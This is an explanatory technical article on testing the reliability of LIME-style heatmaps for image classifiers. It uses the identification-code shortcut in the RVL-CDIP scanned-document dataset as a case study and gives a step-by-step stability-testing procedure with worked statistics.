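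## A test with a known shortcut: identification codes in scanned documents

Scanned documents allow a test of explanations without experts' markings. One widely used collection contains identification codes that are irrelevant to the task, but researchers have shown that classifiers use them.

The collection, RVL-CDIP, has 400,000 greyscale pages in 16 categories, such as invoices, letters and CVs. They come from an archive that became public through lawsuits against US tobacco companies. During the lawsuits, the parties stamped nearly every page with a short identification code, often a Bates number, to keep track of it. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) found at least one code on 92% of 11,200 sampled pages.

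Pages with neighbouring numbers tend to belong to the same category, possibly because companies kept similar documents in the same files and numbered them together. About 99.9% of the codes on handwritten pages begin with 5. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on the codes alone, using features such as their position, format and the categories of training pages with nearby numbers. It chose the right category for 69.2% of test pages, compared with about 6% for random guessing. An earlier paper in ACM's *DocEng '25* (2025) reported roughly 40%, so the figure depends on the method.

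### How much classifiers rely on the codes

In *The Reality of High Performing Deep Learning Models*, Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2024) looked for changes to a page that would alter its predicted category. They found that, across ten classifiers, 25% to 50% of predictions on RVL-CDIP depended strongly on seemingly irrelevant features, and warned that classifiers could recognise some categories from the identification codes alone.

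Larson and Leach measured the effect of the codes by painting them white. The table shows the accuracy of four classifiers. ResNet-50 and DiT use only the page image, LayoutLMv3 also receives the text and its position, and Donut reads the text from the image.

| Classifier | Codes visible | Codes erased from test pages | Codes erased from training and test pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.9% | 87.7% | 90.2% |
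| DiT | 92.8% | 89.4% | 92.2% |
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8% | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| Donut | 95.2% | 84.2% | not retrained |

Erasing the codes made four image models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP 0.3 to 1.8 points more accurate, so it did not make the pages harder to classify in general. The losses in the table therefore come from what the trained classifiers had learned about the codes. ResNet-50 recovered most of its loss when it trained on pages without the codes.

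The loss was concentrated on 3,553 test pages whose correct category was unknown, mixed or uncertain. The seven trained image models lost 11.6 to 18.3 points on these pages and 2.2 to 3.6 on the rest. A classifier seems to rely on the code most when the page's content does not support the label. A faithful explanation of a typical invoice may therefore give its code a low score, and a segmentation that always ranks the code first would be wrong.

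### Nine segmentations of the same pages

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used this collection to test segmentations for LIME in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*. They trained a ResNet-50 on all 16 categories, then explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and the network often confuses. Each explanation used black fill, no ridge penalty and between 100 and 8,000 altered images.

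Telnoff and colleagues segmented the documents with the usual methods, Quickshift and SLIC, and with *optical character recognition* (OCR), software that finds and reads text, which they used to draw a box around each piece of text. They also tried a plain 4 by 4 grid of rectangles, and combinations in which a grid divides the space around the text boxes.

Consistency is the average Spearman correlation between repeated runs. The last column is the insertion score minus the deletion score. With a fixed fill, revealing segments from most to least important produces the same images, in reverse order, as hiding them from least to most important. The difference is therefore a form of Symmetric Relevance Gain, and a random ranking would score about zero.

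| Segmentation | Consistency | R² | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| 4×4 grid only | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one segment | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 | −0.18 |
| Text boxes and 4×4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
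| Text boxes and 10×10 grid | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Text boxes and 20×10 grid | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Text boxes and 30×10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

These figures come from the paper's results table. Its discussion section misquotes the plain grid's deletion score as 0.389 and swaps the deletion scores of quickshift and SLIC.

Quickshift, LIME's default, did worst. Its rankings were barely better than random on the insertion and deletion tests, and repeated runs agreed poorly. The table gives no sample size for these averages, so it does not show whether 8,000 altered images would have been enough for quickshift.

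The distance weighting also matters for anyone repeating the study. Telnoff and colleagues give the weight as exp(−D/σ²), where D is the Euclidean distance between masks and σ is 1. This gives most random masks fairly similar weights, however many segments there are. The lime package squares the distance, so with the same settings and 100 segments, 1,000 masks would carry about as much information as a handful of equally weighted ones.

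### Why some segmentations gave more consistent explanations

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the higher consistency both to segments that match the structure of a document and to the smaller number of segments. The results support the second explanation much better, because the most consistent segmentation was the plain 4×4 grid, which the paper counts as "document-aware" even though it cuts through words, tables and margins.

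Adding a grid to the text boxes leaves every box intact, but consistency fell steadily as the grid became finer. With a grid of 10×10 or finer, the text boxes were less consistent than SLIC. A separate plot of individual pages also shows consistency falling as the number of segments rises, which is expected when more scores are estimated from the same number of altered images.

Consistency depends on more than the number of segments. Treating the rest of the page as one extra segment lowered the consistency of the text boxes from 0.93 to 0.88. Most of the page is then black in half of the altered images, which probably changes the effect of every text box and so adds noise.

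R² is a poor guide to consistency here. R² rose from 0.24 to 0.29 between the 10×10 and 30×10 grids, while consistency fell from 0.76 to 0.62. Quickshift also had a higher R² than SLIC but much lower consistency. Extra coefficients may have inflated R² for the finer segmentations.

### Do text boxes find better evidence?

The insertion and deletion tests suggest that segment shape matters. Text boxes alone scored 0.73 on the combined measure and the plain grid scored 0.46, although both gave consistent rankings. A text box can isolate an important line of text that a grid cell might group with several unimportant ones.

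But the two segmentations also treat the background differently. Text boxes do not cover the blank paper, table lines or pictures between them, so these apparently stay visible in every altered image, and the insertion test starts from a normal page with its text blacked out. With the plain grid, the test starts from a completely black page, which is a harder starting point.

The results for the combined segmentations suggest that this difference is important. Adding intact text boxes to the 4×4 grid lowered the score from 0.46 to 0.39. Text boxes with a 10×10 grid scored almost the same as SLIC on all four of the paper's measures. If the boxes' shape were the main advantage, the combined segmentations should have kept some of that advantage.

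The negative score for text boxes with a single background segment may be an artifact of the test. Suppose the test measures progress by the area hidden, the background covers 72% of the page, and LIME ranks it first. Hiding it could drop the output from nearly 1 to nearly 0 in one step. A straight line between those two points would add 0.36 to the deletion score, which matches the value in the table. The background might be necessary for the prediction, as its high rank would imply, but still lower the explanation's score because it is so large.

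A fairer test of segment shape would use as many SLIC segments as there are text boxes on each page and leave the same background visible for both segmentations.

### How a large segment can hide a small cue

Telnoff and colleagues show two pages on which the identification code scored highest when the segments were text boxes. With SLIC segments, the code on one page received no special importance. On the other page, SLIC split the code among several segments, which still received noticeable scores. The paper attributes the first result to dilution, in which SLIC merges the code with the surrounding background because the code takes up so little space.

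Suppose a page measures 224 by 224 pixels and SLIC divides it into 100 segments of about 500 pixels each. A code 25 pixels long and 4 pixels high would fill a fifth of one segment. LIME can only hide the code together with the other 400 pixels.

When the fill is fixed, merging regions adds their LIME scores rather than averaging them over the pixels. If the paper around the code had no effect on the output, a segment containing both would therefore keep the code's full score, and its rank would not fall. The heatmap would be less precise, because it would colour the margin as well as the code.

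The rank falls when hiding the code's surroundings also changes the prediction. Black fill makes this likely on white paper because it adds a dark block. In an invented example, hiding the code lowers the probability of "invoice" by 0.30, but the dark block around it looks like part of a table and raises the probability by 0.25. If the two effects are additive, the segment scores only 0.05, and a dozen ordinary pieces of text could rank above it.

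SLIC can also split the code into pieces that each score lower than the whole code would, and larger segments can outrank those pieces just because they contain more text. When there are many segments, random noise can move a modest score almost anywhere in the ranking.

### What the check of 60 pages shows

Telnoff and colleagues checked how often this happened on 60 pages. With text boxes, the code ranked first on 15 of them. On 5 of those 15 pages, the code also ranked in the top five with SLIC segments. On the other 10, its SLIC rank averaged about 39 and was 71 at worst.

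The result for text boxes is unlikely to be due to chance. Invoices, budgets and forms in this collection average 132 to 164 words per page, according to Larson and Leach, so OCR probably finds dozens of boxes on many of them. With 30 boxes per page, a random ranking would put the code first on about 2 of 60 pages.

The ranks for SLIC look much more like chance. If SLIC produced 77 segments per page and ranked them randomly, ten codes would have an average rank of 39, and the lowest-placed would be at about 71. Telnoff and colleagues do not report the number of segments, but the match between these figures and the observed ranks suggests that SLIC's explanations of these ten pages contained little or no information about the code. Repeated runs could help identify the cause, because sampling noise would make a code's rank vary widely between runs, whereas a code with a low score under that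 segmentation would rank low in every run.

The comparison also favors text boxes. The 15 pages were on the list because text boxes ranked the code first, so SLIC could only tie or do worse. Even if both segmentations were equally good but noisy, choosing the pages on which one did best would make the other look worse. Telnoff and colleagues do not report SLIC's ranks for the other 45 pages, or how many of the 60 pages had the code ranked first by SLIC but not by text boxes.

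More basically, nobody checked whether the network used the code on these pages. Larson and Leach's results make it plausible, but they averaged accuracy over all 16 categories and measured it on networks they trained themselves. The code could also be the most important box on a page without determining the label.

Hiding only the code on each page would give a direct answer. The classifier would run twice on each of the 60 pages, once with the code and once without it. These 120 runs are only slightly more than the smallest budget for a single LIME explanation in the study. Larson and Leach have released a detector that finds 96.8% of the codes, and copies of the pages with the codes painted white. White matches the paper, so it should disturb the network less than a black bar. Hiding other text of the same size would show whether any drop was specific to the code.

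A large drop in the class score after the code is covered would show that the network used the code on that page. A small drop would be harder to interpret, because some pages have two codes and either might be enough for the prediction. Researchers could then count how often the explanations from each segmentation ranked the code highly on pages where the network used it and on pages where it did not.

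### Segments for documents without OCR

Text boxes also leave out any code that OCR misses, for example because it runs sideways up the margin. If text boxes are the only segments, that code stays visible in every altered image and cannot receive a score. The same is true of logos, table lines and anything else that is not text. The heatmap could still look clean and consistent, so a reader would not be able to tell from it that something was missing.

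*DocXplain* (Saifullah, Agne and colleagues, 2024) avoids OCR partly because it can fail on handwriting. It separates dark ink from light paper, then thickens the ink until nearby marks join. Varying the horizontal and vertical thickening produces segments that roughly match words, lines and blocks of text. SLIC subdivides large pictures and tables, and a grid divides the blank paper.

DocXplain then hides one segment at a time, replacing ink with white and blank paper with black. It divides the drop in output by the segment's area, because hiding a larger segment tends to cause a larger drop. This raises the scores of small cues relative to large ones. If hiding a 100-pixel code lowers the output by 0.10 and hiding a 3,000-pixel paragraph lowers it by 0.30, the code scores ten times as high as the paragraph, whereas LIME would usually rank the paragraph first.

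In tests on ten classifiers, DocXplain generally ranked image regions better than LIME and Kernel SHAP did with SLIC segments. DocXplain differed from the other two methods in its segments, fill and scoring, so the comparison does not show how much the segments contributed. The test also swapped black and white when it removed parts of the page, much as DocXplain does when it calculates its scores, which may have given DocXplain an advantage.

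## How to test whether an explanation is stable enough to rely on

A user can test a heatmap by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the conclusion still holds. The user can start by repeating the run on the same segmentation to measure random noise, because a difference between two segmentations means little without that baseline. The next tests change the segments, the fill, the image and the classifier, in that order. Finally, the user can hide the region in question directly, without relying on the heatmap.

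### Start from a claim

A testable claim specifies a label, a region and a comparison. "The network looks at the right part of the image" is too vague to test. Suppose a network gives an X-ray a 0.90 probability of "collapsed lung", and a developer suspects that the network relies on the chest drain. The claim might be that hiding the drain lowers this probability more than hiding other regions of the same size. The developer should outline the drain before looking at any heatmap, because an outline drawn afterwards is likely to follow whichever segments scored highest.

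The claim also determines how much variation is acceptable. If the developer only wants to know whether the drain raises the output, its score can move between 0.10 and 0.34 without changing the answer. If the claim is that the drain matters more than anything else in the picture, the drain has to rank first in every test. A claim about the size of the effect allows the least variation, because the score itself must stay roughly the same.

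### Repeat with new seeds, then raise the budget

A *seed* is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and two LIME runs with the same seed use the same masks. A script with a fixed seed therefore returns the same heatmap every time, even if the explanation is noisy. A stability test has to change the seed for the masks between runs and keep the segmentation the same. Tan and colleagues did this by fixing quickshift's seed at 2023 and varying only LIME's.

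For each run, the developer records the drain's score, its rank and the top five segments. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), an early study of LIME's uncertainty, explained a single data point many times and counted how often each feature appeared among the top few. The developer can count segments the same way. A segment that appears in the top five in all ten runs is much safer to rely on than one that appears in only four.

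The next step is to double the number of altered images from 1,000 to 2,000, and then to 4,000, until the rankings stop changing. This rule can mislead if used carelessly, because sampling until a ranking passes a significance test produces false results more often than the test's stated error rate. Each extra check is another chance for a ranking to pass because of noise (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024, *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*).

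One of their remedies is to estimate the necessary sample size from the first results and then test on fresh samples. Applied to whole LIME runs, their formula gives the number of runs that should separate two segments:

m = (1.96 / gap)² × (s₁² + s₂²).

Here, gap is the difference between the two average scores, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the scores between runs, and 1.96 corresponds to an error rate of 5%. If the drain averages 0.12, the runner-up averages 0.09, and both have a standard deviation of 0.02, four runs are enough. If the runner-up averages 0.11, it takes 31. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest adding a margin of about 10%. LIME scores all segments from the same masks, so the fresh samples have to be completely new runs.

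Some rankings will not stabilize within a practical number of model evaluations. Goldwasser and Hooker tested Shapley estimates on five tabular datasets with 12 to 30 features. On German Credit, which has 20 features, they could not confirm even the top feature at the 5% level for more than a quarter of the inputs. An image with 72 segments has more features that could rank first.

A user can also estimate the noise from a single run, either by bootstrapping its samples, as SLICE does, or by using BayesLIME, which gives each score an uncertainty interval. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) tested BayesLIME's 95% intervals on images of the handwritten digit 4. Coverage was 95.7% with a weak prior, but only 72.2% with one of the strong priors. Like repeated runs, these intervals describe the noise under one segmentation and don't show what another segmentation would give.

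### Published stability indices and their thresholds

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two measures of agreement between repeated runs, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The *Variables Stability Index* (VSI) is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common, taken over all pairs of runs. The *Coefficients Stability Index* (CSI) puts a 95% confidence interval around each feature's score and measures how often the intervals from two runs overlap. Visani and colleagues demonstrated both indices on a credit-scoring model, with ten runs and seven features per explanation, and consider them suitable for images too.

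By default, LIME's image code fits the surrogate model to every segment, so every run uses the same segments and the VSI is 100 however noisy the scores are. The VSI is informative only if the user applies it to the top five segments. Even then, it is not interchangeable with Jaccard overlap, because two top-five lists that share three segments have a VSI of 60 and a Jaccard overlap of 0.43.

A more basic problem with the CSI is that it can be high even when scores vary widely between runs. Suppose a score varies between runs with standard deviation s, and LIME estimates s correctly. Two 95% intervals then fail to overlap only if the scores differ by more than 3.92s, which happens in about 0.6% of pairs, so the CSI is about 99 whatever the size of s. A low CSI mainly shows that LIME's standard errors are too small, which can happen when a narrow kernel gives most of the weight to a few samples.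 This may be why the CSI was low in the example that Visani and colleagues call unstable, which used a poor kernel width and ridge penalty.

Visani and colleagues describe in words what high and low values of the indices mean but give no cut-off. Later work uses the indices for comparison. *OptiLIME* (2020) combines them with R² when choosing LIME's settings, and *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) uses them to compare implementations of LIME.

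A cut-off for one index would not carry over to another. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) proposes a new index for tabular data and compares it with a baseline index. For LIME explanations of random forests on three datasets, the new index gave 0.75 to 0.83 and the baseline gave 0.29 to 0.62. A pass mark of 0.7 would therefore accept the explanations for all three datasets under the new index and reject them all under the baseline.

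No one appears to have validated a threshold for any of these indices. Doing so would require testing how often explanations above the threshold are correct, using images for which the correct explanation is known. Visani and colleagues acknowledge that LIME can give similar explanations on repeated runs and still describe the model badly. A threshold for consistency would also favour coarse segmentations. The 4×4 grid gave the most consistent rankings for scanned documents, but each cell covers a sixteenth of the page.

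### Change the segments

The developer now repeats the runs with other segmentations. A reasonable set is SLIC with about 50 and about 100 segments, Felzenszwalb's method, a 7×7 grid, and the same grid shifted by half a cell. The fill should be a fixed colour at this stage, because a mean-colour fill changes with the segments.

Moving the grid tests the effect of where the borders fall. In an image 224 pixels wide, the cells of a 7×7 grid are 32 pixels wide. Moving the grid 16 pixels right and 16 down centres the new cells on the corners of the old ones and leaves half-width cells along the edges. If a region scores highly with the grid in one position but not the other, the border placement produced the high score. Pihlgren and Främling note that the original version of RISE shifts its masks so that the same pixels are not always at the centre. LIME and Kernel SHAP need a separate run for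 each grid position.

The number of altered images should grow at least in proportion to the number of segments. A user who generates 1,000 altered images for 50 segments should generate at least 4,000 for 200 segments.

The R² that LIME reports is a poor guide for choosing among segmentations, because extra segments inflate it. Running the classifier on a few hundred new masks and calculating R² on those avoids this problem. With 200 segments and 1,000 samples, a surrogate model fitted to pure noise would score about −0.25 on the new masks, compared with 0.20 on the masks used to fit it.

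Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, compared how the seed and the number of segments affect LIME's explanations, using 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four networks. For each setting, they averaged LIME's insertion score over all the photographs. This average varied 130.5 times as much when they changed the number of segments as when they changed the seed.

That ratio exaggerates the difference for a single photograph. Seed noise is random, so averaging over 1,735 photographs shrinks it by a factor of about 42. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent tendency for finer segments to score higher or lower. On one photograph, the segment count might matter only about three times as much as the seed, though it could matter more if its effect differs between photographs. The ratio also depends on which segment counts Bansal and colleagues tried.

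### Compare heatmaps whose segments differ

Segment 12 in one segmentation has no counterpart in another, so the user has to convert both explanations to a common form before comparing them, usually by assigning the scores to pixels. Most heatmaps give every pixel its segment's full score, as *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) describes for LIME. Another option is to divide each segment's score equally among its pixels. A third is to add up the scores inside a fixed region, such as the outline of the drain.

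The choice of segmentation can change which region ranks highest. Suppose that in a chest X-ray, a drain covers 400 pixels and has a score of 0.30, while the lung covers 4,000 pixels and has a total score of 0.40. If their effects are additive, cutting a region divides its score among the pieces. A segmentation that leaves the lung whole ranks it above the drain, but one that cuts it into ten equal pieces with equal scores gives each piece 0.04 and ranks the drain first.

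| Comparison | Lung in one segment | Lung in ten segments |
|---|---|---|
| Highest segment score | Lung, 0.40 against 0.30 | Drain, 0.30 against 0.04 |
| Highest score per 1,000 pixels | Drain, 0.75 against 0.10 | Drain, 0.75 against 0.10 |
| Highest total inside the outline | Lung, 0.40 against 0.30 | Lung, 0.40 against 0.30 |

A developer who ranks segments would conclude that the two explanations contradict each other, but they agree on both score per pixel and total score. The scores per pixel support the claim that the drain matters more than an equal area of lung, and the totals support the claim that the lung as a whole matters more than the drain. The first claim is the relevant one when comparing regions of the same size.

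Scores per pixel magnify noise in small segments, because a small segment's score has about as much noise as a large one's but is divided by a smaller area. A meaningless score of 0.01 on a 50-pixel segment becomes 0.20 per 1,000 pixels, twice the lung's value.

Totals are harder to calculate when a segment crosses the outline. If a segment of 1,000 pixels scores 0.30 and 400 of its pixels lie on the drain, spreading the score evenly gives the drain 0.12. The true share could be anything from 0 to 0.30, or outside that range if the two parts have opposite effects. The tool by Hryniewska and colleagues avoids this problem. With other software, the user can cut every segment along the outline before running LIME.

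Measures of agreement between heatmaps also need adjusting for segment size. Five segments out of 50 equal ones cover 10% of the image, and five out of 200 cover 2.5%. Even if the smaller area lies entirely within the larger one, the Jaccard overlap is only 0.25. Comparing equal areas, such as the top 10% of pixels in each heatmap, is fairer. Spearman correlation over pixels gives large segments more influence, so it can be high because two heatmaps match in the background.

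Edge-based measures are the least suitable for testing stability. Bansal and colleagues compared LIME heatmaps from different seeds and found high agreement on a measure of edge directions. They attribute this agreement to the SLIC borders, which were the same in every heatmap regardless of the scores.

### Split the variance

Once the user has a comparable number for every heatmap, such as the total inside the drain's outline, they can separate the effect of the seeds from the effect of the segmentations. For example, if two runs with different seeds give the drain 0.30 and 0.34 under one segmentation, and 0.10 and 0.14 under another, the totals differ by 0.04 between seeds, while the averages differ by 0.20 between segmentations.

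The average of all four is 0.22. The squared differences from it are 0.0064, 0.0144, 0.0144 and 0.0064, so the total variance is 0.0104. The two segmentations have averages of 0.32 and 0.12, each 0.10 away from 0.22, so the variance between segmentations is 0.0100. Within each segmentation, the runs lie 0.02 from their own average, which gives a variance of 0.0004. The two parts add up to the total:

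0.0104 = 0.0100 + 0.0004.

Differences between segmentations account for 96% of the variance. Using more altered images could remove at most the remaining 0.0004, which would lower the standard deviation from 0.102 to 0.100, so the extra computing time would be wasted. All four scores are positive, so they support the claim that the drain raises the output, but they vary too much to support any claim about the size of its effect.

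Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the same law of total variance in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* to distinguish uncertainty about the network from randomness in the explanation method. They note that drawing one random state per sampled network gives the total variance but not its two parts. Similarly, a user who changes both the seed and the segmentation on every run cannot tell which caused the differences, so each segmentation needs to be run with at least two seeds.

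With few seeds, the split needs a correction because noise in the runs also makes the segmentations' averages differ. The standard correction uses sample variances, which divide by one less than the number of values. It divides the within-segmentation variance by the number of seeds and subtracts the result from the variance of the averages. In the example, the two averages have a sample variance of 0.0200 and the variance within segmentations is 0.0008, so the corrected estimate for the segmentations is 0.0200 − 0.0008/2 = 0.0196. This is still 96% of the new total of 0.0204.

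The correction matters more when the runs are noisy. If the scores were 0.20 and 0.30 under one segmentation and 0.24 and 0.34 under the other, the averages would be 0.25 and 0.29. The sample variance of these averages is 0.0008, but we would expect 0.0025 from noise alone. The corrected estimate is therefore negative, which the user should treat as zero. These runs give no evidence that the segmentation matters, and more samples would reduce the noise.

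Two segmentations are too few to estimate the variance between segmentations reliably, so five segmentations with five seeds each is a better design. The estimate still applies only to the segmentations the user chose. Three SLIC settings that differ slightly will produce a small variance, but a wider selection may produce a larger one.

The choice between raw totals and shares can also change the conclusion here, because LIME scores don't have a fixed sum. If the scores for the whole image totaled 1.0 under the first segmentation and 0.375 under the second, the drain's average share would be 32% under both, and the large variance between segmentations would disappear.

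### Change the fill

Trying several fills is useful only if they are of different kinds. Lindl and colleagues tried eight simple fills on a photograph of a band-aid, and LIME did not rank the band-aid first with any of them, but it did with inpainting. All eight were flat patches, and a patch's outline can reveal what it covers. A better set would be one flat colour, a blur and an inpainted background.

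The user should also look at a few altered images and the classifier's outputs for them before interpreting a low score, because the hidden object may still be recognisable. In some of Lindl and colleagues' examples, the classifier's confidence fell sharply only when they extended the inpainted area by eight pixels.

Insertion and deletion tests cannot show which fill is right, because their results also depend on the fill. For example, suppose a linear model has two pixels with values 0.9 and 0.5 and weights 1 and 3. With black fill, hiding the first pixel lowers the output by 0.9 and hiding the second lowers it by 1.5, so the second pixel should rank first. With a grey fill of 0.5, the drops are 0.4 and 0, so the first pixel should rank first. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) makes a similar argument for linear models. When the test uses black fill, any method that ranks pixels differently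 from gradient times pixel value gets a lower score.

Real networks show the same dependence. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) found that, for methods related to integrated gradients, changing the fill barely altered how the heatmaps looked but significantly affected their insertion and deletion scores. The scores were best when the explanation used the same fills as the test (black for deletion and a blur for insertion). Pihlgren and Främling chose SRG partly because insertion and deletion, used separately, rank explanation methods inconsistently when the fill changes. A user who relies on any of these tests should repeat it with a fill that the explanation did not use.

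### Make small changes to the image

Slightly shifting or brightening an X-ray should not change the explanation much if the network's prediction stays the same. The condition matters because a different prediction needs a different explanation.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) built a benchmark, the *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS), that compares the heatmaps from before and after a change to an image only if the most probable label stays the same. Without this filter, up to 99% of the pairs would have had different predicted labels. They used about 70,000 images from ImageNet, MS COCO and CIFAR-10, and four networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They rotated each image by 15 degrees, moved it by 20 pixels, made it 1.5 times as bright, added noise or compressed it heavily as a JPEG.

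The FASS score averages three measures of similarity between the two heatmaps: Spearman correlation, the Jaccard overlap of the 100 highest values, and structural similarity, which compares local patterns.

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

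The ranking was the same on all three datasets. It doesn't cover the forms of SHAP that use segments, since GradientSHAP scores individual pixels.

The 99% figure is a good reason to filter, but it isn't an estimate for a normal classifier. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar enlarged CIFAR-10's tiny pictures sevenfold and classified them with networks that still used ImageNet labels. For MS COCO, they gave the networks a new output layer that was apparently never trained. Labels from such networks change easily. The ImageNet figures contradict each other. In one table, an average of 63.3% of predictions are unchanged, but in another, the highest values for the five changes average only 41%.

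LIME's last place is also hard to interpret. The benchmark segments each image afresh with quickshift, so its LIME scores combine the effects of the changed image, new segments and probably new random masks. It apparently doesn't rotate the second heatmap back before comparing, so an explanation that correctly moved with a rotated object would lose points. With about 100 segments, each segment covers roughly 500 pixels, which gives 1,500 equal heatmap values across the three colour channels. The "100 highest values" therefore come from an arbitrary part of a single segment.

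Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that LIME preserves the ranking of features comparatively well, with a Spearman score of 0.58 on ImageNet. But they rescale the correlation so that 0.5 means no relation, which makes 0.58 equivalent to an ordinary correlation of only 0.16. Grad-CAM's 0.97 corresponds to 0.93. Its heatmaps start from a coarse 7×7 map, which Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar think absorbs small changes. Grad-CAM's stability, like that of a coarse grid, may therefore come partly from showing less detail.

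For a single image, gentler changes are more useful, such as a shift of two pixels or a 5% change in brightness. The user should discard any version in which the label changes or its probability moves by more than a few percentage points, and undo the shift before comparing heatmaps. The user can move the old segments along with the image to test the classifier's response, or segment the changed image again to test the whole procedure, including whether a slight change produces different segments. In both cases, differences between heatmaps are evidence of instability only if they are larger than the differences between runs with different random seeds.

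### Compare with a randomised network

If a heatmap would look the same for an untrained network, it is no evidence about the trained one. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking for this by comparing heatmaps from trained and untrained networks. They found that several gradient-based methods produced heatmaps for an untrained network that resembled the output of an edge detector and still looked reasonable to people.

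One randomised network is not enough to check LIME explanations. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) applied the check to audioLIME, a version for music that hides components such as the vocals, and noted that single explanations reveal little. It used ten untrained networks and one excerpt from every test song, and counted which components came first. The method passed because the top components varied randomly for the untrained networks but not for the trained ones.

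For an image, the user can keep the segments, masks and fill, replace the network with ten randomised copies, and count how many copies rank the same segment first as the trained network does. With 50 segments, the chance of at least one match is about 18% even if each copy picks its top segment at random. Six matches out of ten would suggest that the segment ranks first because of its size or its contrast with the fill. The comparison should use the scores themselves rather than a heatmap, because an untrained network's output may hardly change between masks, and a heatmap that scales its colours to the highest score would make even tiny effects look strong.

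### Hide the region itself

The last test uses the classifier directly, without LIME or SHAP. The developer hides the drain, using the outline from the first step plus a margin of a few pixels, and runs the classifier. The developer then moves the same outline to 19 other places, hiding each one and running the classifier again. If the drain were no different from the other places, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of causing the largest drop in the classifier's score. The developer repeats the test with each of the three fills.

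Hiding LIME's top segment instead would be less informative, because that segment might contain both the drain and part of the lung. A large drop in the classifier's score would not show which one mattered.

Even if the drop is small, the network may still use the drain, because the dressing around it might be enough on its own to produce the label. The developer can check this by hiding the drain and dressing together.

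The heatmap and this test can also disagree without either being wrong. LIME's scores mostly reflect how the classifier responds to images with about half of their segments missing, while this test measures its response to the X-ray with one thing removed. This test is therefore stronger evidence for a claim about the original X-ray.

### What to report and what it costs

A published explanation should come with enough detail for someone else to repeat it and see how far it can be trusted:

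- the claim, the label and its probability on the original image
- the image size, the segmentation algorithm with its settings, and the number of segments it produced
- the fill, sampling scheme, budget, distance, kernel width and ridge penalty, with software versions
- the number of seeds, and the agreement between runs with the name of the measure and the number of top segments it covers
- R² on new masks
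- how the scores were projected onto pixels, and whether they are per segment or per pixel
- the variance between seeds and between segmentations, with the list of segmentations
- results for the other fills, the randomised networks and the changed images, including how many changed images kept their label
- the drop in output after hiding the region, next to the drops for the control regions.

Most of the cost lies in running the classifier. With 1,000 altered images per explanation, the full set of tests looks like this:

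| Test | Explanations | Classifier calls |
|---|---|---|
| Five seeds for each of five segmentations | 25 | 25,000 |
| Two more fills for each segmentation | 10 | 10,000 |
| Five small changes to the image | 5 | 5,000 |
| Ten randomised networks | 10 | 10,000 |
| Drain and 19 control regions, three fills | none | 60 |

Lindl and colleagues measured 4 seconds per LIME explanation, so the 50 explanations would take a little over three minutes. Inpainting takes about three times as long per explanation, and a sampling budget of 4,000 would quadruple the total time. Trying other kernel widths or ridge penalties requires no extra calls to the classifier, because LIME can refit the surrogate model to outputs it already has.

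The direct test needs by far the fewest model calls. A developer who can outline the region in advance may as well run it first, and make the other 50,000 calls only if the heatmap itself is needed as evidence for a claim.
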